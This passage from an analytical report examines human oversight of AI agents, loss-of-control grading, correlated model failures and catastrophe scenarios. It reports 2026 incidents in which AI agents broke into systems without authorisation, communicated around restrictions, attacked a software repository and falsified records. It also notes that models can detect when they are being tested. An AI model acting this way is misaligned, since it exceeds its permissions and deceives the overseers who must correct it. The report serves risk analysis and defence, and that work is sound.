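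In the last row, a hypothetical automated check flags 500 actions, including 45 of the 50 errors. The reviewer has almost a minute for each flagged action and catches 60% of the 45 errors, or 27. In total, 23 errors get through: five that the software missed and 18 that it flagged but the reviewer approved. If nobody could overrule the software, only the five would get through, but 455 harmless actions would stay blocked.

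Similarly, in Yan's experiment the model had flagged all seven unwanted actions, so each one that went ahead in that group did so because a person approved it.

### Better uses of human attention

Automated checks can help by giving people fewer decisions to make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. But attackers can exploit the reviewer's habits. The same document describes work at Google DeepMind to anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

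People may also do better by watching an agent and interrupting it than by approving every step. Experienced Claude Code users tend to work this way. The Singapore document interprets this habit as oversight changing with experience rather than disappearing, but that doesn't show how many errors those users miss. Interrupting also fails if the agent can do something irreversible before anyone reacts.

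People can also review an agent's plan before work starts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans, though they may just have more preferences about them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers do much of their oversight early, by setting limits and planning with the agent. But Mitchell and colleagues, citing this line of research, warn that developers tend to assume the agent will do what its plan says.

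Reviewing a sample of decisions is useful where one faulty decision does limited harm. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI test grader initially tried to regrade every test. They later decided checking a subset was more realistic, and they thought extreme scores and unusual answers deserved extra attention.

Suppose a reviewer in the example above checks a random 5% of the 10,000 actions each day and recognises 60% of the errors in that sample. The reviewer has about a 78% chance of finding at least one of the day's 50 errors. If all 50 have the same cause, finding one may be enough to fix the rest. But the sample includes only two or three of the 50 errors on an average day, so sampling is a poor way to stop a single disastrous action.

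Human involvement can also introduce errors, as when a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked about 6% of the actions the agent needed to take. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but it also made them focus on the agent's chosen path and notice less of the rest of the page.

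A broader 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most valuable when they have information the AI doesn't have, such as that a patient has just developed a stomach ulcer.

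Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies test their reviewers by planting known errors among an agent's outputs and counting how many each reviewer catches. A reviewer who misses several in a row could get a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer could learn to spot obvious fakes and still miss subtle mistakes.

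## How far is each domain from catastrophic damage?

No AI system is publicly known to have caused catastrophic damage entirely by itself. Ordinary software has, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in July 2024. In nearly every domain, AI still lacks something it would need to do as much harm, such as control of the right equipment or a way to reach many people at once. Software agents are probably the closest, because they already act within seconds on systems that many organisations share.

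### From an error to a catastrophe

AI systems make mistakes all the time, and most do little harm. Four things usually have to come together before a mistake causes catastrophic damage:

1. The AI has the authority to act. Either nobody has to approve the action, or the person who approves it doesn't really check.
2. The action reaches many people, machines or accounts.
3. The harm spreads before people can notice it and respond.
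4. The independent limits fail, or nobody built any.

Knight Capital's trading software acted without human approval and lost more than $460 million before staff stopped it, but Knight itself bore almost all of the loss. The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes controlled only one aircraft at a time, but each aircraft carried well over 100 people, so a single failure was enough to cause catastrophic damage.

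Errors that build up slowly can also do great damage if they stay hidden. Robodebt cost the Australian government well over US$1 billion, although four years of wrong bills may not count as one incident.

One cause can meet several of the four conditions together, so multiplying their separate probabilities can underestimate the danger. For example, an update that crashes a computer may also stop it from downloading the repair. If each condition had a one in ten chance of being met and they were unrelated, all four would coincide once in 10,000 errors, but shared causes can make this more frequent.

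### How the Playbook grades a loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for descriptions of people losing control of an AI. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were detailed enough to put a cost on. They grade scenarios by *severity*, which is how many people suffer and how badly, and by *persistence*, which is how hard it is to stop the AI and interrupt the harm it has started. There are three grades:

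- A *deviation* does less than about $1.4 billion of damage and is easy to contain. One example is an OpenAI agent that bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- A *bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline.
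- A *strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues' Playbook doesn't count deviations as loss of control, though it says some may be early warnings of worse events. None of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents appears to have cost anywhere near $1.4 billion, so by this measure they were deviations too.

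They mostly recommend restricting AI in dangerous settings rather than banning it, but they would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. They reason from a *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. From then on, a malfunction is enough to cause one. The AI might pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, or break in a way nobody foresaw. Older GPT models, for instance, responded to the meaningless string "SolidGoldMagikarp" by explaining the word "distribute". Nobody had predicted this fault. It was harmless in a chatbot, but there is no way to prove in advance that a system has no others like it.

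Suppose an AI in charge of nuclear missiles had a one in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that launched them. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one launch would be nearly 5%. People can learn from most failures and repair the system, but the first failure here could kill millions.

Human officers and old electronics can also fail, and they have raised false alarms. But people have sometimes recognized that an alarm was false, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. The case against giving an AI direct control is strong because it would remove the chance for a person to do this.

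Stix and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that society will almost certainly face a loss of control once it reaches a state of vulnerability. They give no probabilities, and their conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If engineers halved that one in 1,000 chance every year, the total risk over all future years would be about 0.2%.

### The domains compared

The table applies the five questions to each domain and names the step that is still missing.

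| Domain | What AI does alone | Time to take effect | Can anyone undo it? | Reach of one fault | Independent limits | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Nearly all driving | Under a second | Not a crash | Thousands of cars | Few | Many severe crashes before the company stops the fleet |
| Insulin pumps | Sets doses, mostly by written rules | Minutes to hours | Often, if someone notices | Every user of a product | Weak, since dose caps are software | The same dangerous dose for many users at once |
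| Diagnosis and prescribing | Eye screening and a few pilots | Days to months | Often | One product's patients | Pharmacists and drug lists | Wide use with dangerous drugs |
| Benefits, credit, insurance | Many approvals, some penalties | Days | The money, but not always the harm | Hundreds of thousands of people | Courts and appeals, both slow | Sudden harm, since it builds up over years |
| Trading | Most orders | Microseconds | Rarely | A whole market, if firms react alike | Price bands, halts, clearing | Failure of those limits |
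| Power and water | Forecasts, some batteries and cooling | Seconds to a day | Supply, but not deaths | A whole grid | Relays, reserves, manual control | Authority over the main switches and valves |
| Conventional weapons | Some defensive fire and drone attacks | Seconds | No | Usually one target per weapon | Range and explosive power | Many weapons making the same mistake |
| Nuclear weapons | No launch decision, as far as anyone knows | Minutes | No | Whole countries | Keys and coded orders | Authority to launch |
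| Software agents | Most routine actions | Seconds | Often, with backups | Every customer of a shared system | Sandboxes and separate backups, if used | A harmful change to a widely shared system |
| Laboratories | Choice of experiments | Hours | Usually | One laboratory | The materials in stock | Dangerous materials that can spread |

Some of these missing steps offer much better protection than others. An AI cannot turn the keys in an American missile silo, and giving it that power would take a deliberate decision by a government. Robotaxi fleets, by contrast, become capable of more damage simply by growing. For software agents, the missing step may be only a permission that a busy engineer grants.

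Human approval is also weaker protection than it appears in a table, since a person very likely approved the strike on the school in Minab. Software that proposes targets already has wide reach, and it also has most of the authority if officers approve its proposals without checking them.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

A faulty software update from the American security company CrowdStrike shows how much damage one error can do even when no AI is involved. The company's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack and runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

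At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a small file to help its Falcon security software detect a new kind of attack. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value in the 21st place, and the software that checked new files before release was written as if all 21 would be supplied.

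CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them crashed again whenever they restarted, so they couldn't download the corrected version, and staff had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its customers' Windows machines were back online after six days and about 99% after ten.

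Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at about $500 million. If losses were proportional to the number of computers affected, a failure on about 1.6 million of them, less than a fifth as many, would have cost $1 billion.

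CrowdStrike's update met all four conditions for a catastrophe. The company's software had deep access to its customers' machines, the file reached millions of them, and it did so within 78 minutes. Fourth, CrowdStrike did not send this type of file to a small group of customers first, as it does now. This condition was the easiest to prevent. If the company had started with 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it could then have stopped the rollout.

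Stix and colleagues' method handles this kind of event poorly because it uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. A failure that people fix in ten days gets the same persistence score as one of equal cost that lasts for years. They acknowledge that money is an imperfect measure. They convert dollars to a score from 0 to 100, on which $1.4 billion scores 62 and every tenfold increase adds about 7 points, so CrowdStrike's failure would score 66. The method would still place that failure above its threshold for a deviation if an AI had caused it, and an AI agent with permission to release such files could cause a similar failure without being clever or malicious.

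### What one bad update could do to 4,000 cars

How many people could one bad update hurt if it reached all of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars? A rough calculation needs several assumptions:

- Each car drives 200 miles a day, so the fleet drives 800,000 miles.
- Half the cars are on the road at any moment.
- One crash in 20 kills or seriously injures somebody, and only one person.

If an update made the cars crash 100 times as often as human drivers, they would crash 406 times per million miles, based on the human rate of 4.06 from Teoh and colleagues. The fleet would have about 325 crashes a day, or 13 to 14 an hour, and would kill or seriously injure about 16 people a day. At that rate, it would take more than three days to pass the threshold of 50. The company would surely notice much sooner. If it grounded the fleet within two hours, there would be about 27 crashes and one or two serious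 casualties.

A fault that affects every car at the same moment would be far worse. If a date-handling error made all 2,000 cars on the road lose control at midnight, nobody could intervene, and about 100 people would die or be seriously injured, which would be catastrophic damage. Sending the update to 40 cars first would help only if the fault appeared in those cars before the rest of the fleet installed the update. In that case, about 20 of the 40 would crash, and perhaps one person would die or be seriously injured.

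| Fault | 4,000 cars | 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the human crash rate, stopped after two hours | 1 or 2 casualties | About 7 |
| Every car on the road crashes at once | About 100 | About 500 |

The second column uses the fleet size that Waymo reportedly plans for the end of 2027. One casualty in 20 crashes is a guess for city streets and would be too low for freeways. The calculation leaves out people who die because stalled cars block an ambulance. Losing today's entire fleet would probably not be catastrophic damage, since 4,000 cars at an assumed $150,000 each are worth $600 million.

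Even so, a Waymo fleet seems to be only one unlikely event away from catastrophic damage, but far from society-wide harm. A crash that kills 100 people is about as deadly as losing a mid-sized airliner.

### Access that nobody granted

All of this assumes that an AI can harm only what people have connected it to. The 2026 break-ins are evidence against this, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered systems nobody had given them access to. Stix and colleagues had described this route a year earlier. A state of vulnerability can arise because people give an AI too much access, or because the AI gains access by exploiting a weakness.

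*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions two more cases. OpenAI's agents used an old wiki website to communicate despite restrictions, and they attacked a software repository, apparently to upload malicious software. The repository attack is more worrying because thousands of programs may automatically install what a repository distributes, so an agent that breaks into one gains a wide reach it would otherwise lack.

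The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology. They accept that such incidents are serious but see them mainly as security failures. They think companies could have prevented the Hugging Face attack with known methods of *AI control*, which means restricting and monitoring agents on the assumption that they may misbehave. They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would identify the specific harms it could do, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and build defences against each.

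Some people think that dangerous behaviour appears gradually, so society sees it while it is still fairly harmless. They point out that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. But Anthropic took months to find its own incidents, so even clumsy agents can go unseen for a long time if nobody looks.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in their earlier work they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These are large concessions, because the argument that control methods work depends on companies using them. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

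Their reply is most persuasive where a safeguard, such as a one-way data link out of a plant, doesn't depend on software the agent can reach, and least persuasive for internet services, where an agent may need only a stolen password to get into a system used by millions.

### Many small delegations

An AI may never break in anywhere and still end up with too much control, because people hand it over a little at a time. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

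1. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. That need gives people some power over them. A government that depends on taxes from wages, for instance, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated.
3. As AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.
4. Companies and states that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't, so each has a reason to hand over more.
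5. The changes reinforce one another. Businesses that profit from automation can pay for political influence, and then obtain laws that favour more automation.

People can lose the ability to take decisions back from AI even if no AI malfunctions or seeks power and no single step looks alarming. Suppose that every year a hospital hands over to AI 5% of the decisions its staff still make. After 10 years, AI makes about 40% of the decisions that people used to make, and after 20 years about 64%. By then, the hospital may no longer employ enough doctors to take them back.

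Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their grades because it is too uncertain to quantify, but they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" with no clear starting point.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, raise a similar worry about American infrastructure. They expect AI to displace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse a decision. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. AI also depends on infrastructure for electricity, water and communications. If a grid came to rely on AI in a distant data centre, a power failure could disable the AI just when operators needed it to restore power.

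Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, which goes further than most utilities report. Their advice to keep a manual fallback doesn't depend on this claim, because a utility can keep one cheaply while its staff still know how to use it, and rebuilding one later would cost much more.

The main reply to fears of a rapid handover is that institutions are slow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of change depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They note, for example, that clinical trials would still take years even if AI discovered drugs much faster. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

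There is good evidence for this in banking, medicine and power, where organisations have mostly kept AI to advisory work. There is less evidence in software, where Anthropic made automated approval the default for many of its coding users on a single day.

Slow change also doesn't fully answer an argument about gradual change. It gives people time to notice that they are losing control, but they may not use that time. Kapoor and colleagues seem to agree, since they say the most neglected defence against AI risks is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. They don't want to preserve every existing arrangement, though, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Waymo's crash record is a fair reason for that criticism.

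The evidence for gradual disempowerment is still thin. People have delegated work to machines for centuries without losing control of their governments, and voters can pass laws to keep humans in particular jobs. But the argument depends on AI eventually replacing most human work, and if that happens, the precedents are much less reassuring.

### Shared models

A third reason to distrust the table is that it treats domains separately, while a hospital, a bank and a water company may all use the same AI model. One flaw could then affect all three, and each might mistake its own failure for an isolated fault.

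Shared models also make safeguards weaker than they appear. Suppose one AI makes a decision and another checks it, and each misses 10% of dangerous errors. Together they miss 1% of these errors if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10%, the same as with no second check, if they are copies of the same model that always miss the same errors.

Buying the second model from a different company may help less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one large set of test questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions tested knowledge, not live systems, but the result suggests that different companies' models share many blind spots.

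Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 that much of daily life depends on a few huge cloud companies. They write that several large outages have since confirmed this, and they see the same concentration in AI.

Three things reduce the danger. Customers give the same model different tools and instructions, so a flaw that wipes a database at one company may produce only a badly worded email at another. A supplier can repair a shared flaw everywhere at once. Customers can often delay an update until others have tried it. None of these protected CrowdStrike's customers, who all used the program for the same purpose, had to repair each machine by hand and received the file automatically.

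Correlated failure is therefore the strongest of the three objections. It doesn't depend on an agent breaking in or on a long social trend, and ordinary software has already caused such failures, at a cost of billions.

### How soon could the distance shrink?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timeline for AI to surpass human experts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

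The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself, which the forecasters convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

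A forecast that moves this far in three months is probably not very stable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published that August, reported that the group's timelines had hardly changed. One of the group's simpler methods still gives mid-2028. The group may also tend to overestimate the speed of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure later revised to about 75%. But if METR is right, AI is now speeding up research five months ahead of that scenario, so the earlier shortfall may be a poor guide.

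Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful about AI that automates its own research. AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly, so the main disagreement is about how far institutions will limit what better AI can do.

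Some domains are probably closer to catastrophic damage than others. A superhuman AI researcher would not by itself gain control of a power grid, because a utility would still have to connect it, test it and satisfy regulators. AI companies face far fewer such barriers and adopt their own tools quickly, which is why Stix and colleagues class AI research as a high-stakes setting. A misaligned system there could influence the next models, which hospitals, banks and armies might then use without knowing anything was wrong. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If their forecast dates are even roughly right, slow adoption in other domains would provide much less protection than it does now.

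### Signs to watch

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to detect threats early. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- attempts to avoid shutdown
- taking resources without authorisation
- pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

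Its warning levels run from 0, where nobody has seen any of these behaviours, to 5, where people can no longer correct the system. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, deliberate concealment, measurable harm, or at least three of the behaviours in one case.

The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents took unauthorised resources, falsified some of their records and harmed another company, which suggests level 4. The level matters only if someone is required to act on it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

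Good results in safety tests are also less reassuring than they used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. It therefore makes sense to watch what people let AI do as well as how the AI behaves. Several changes would be measurable:

| Step | Sign that the distance is shrinking |
|---|---|
| Authority | A utility lets learned software operate major switches or valves with no conventional controller checking it |
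| Reach | One model comes to handle the same task for most of an industry, or updates reach everyone at once |
| Speed | Agents do more in the time it takes a company to discover a problem |
| Independent limits | Companies or regulators loosen hard caps, or an agent gets past one in normal use |

Time to discovery may be the most useful of these measures, because companies can measure it after every incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended. If the next discovery takes an hour, the distance from catastrophic damage will have grown, even if the agents are more capable.

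Near misses can also show where safeguards are weak. When only the last safeguard stops an error, all the earlier ones have failed, but a company that counts only damage would miss those failures. Utilities and hospitals can look for these weaknesses without waiting for an error by switching the AI off during a planned drill and timing how long staff take to get things running safely without it.
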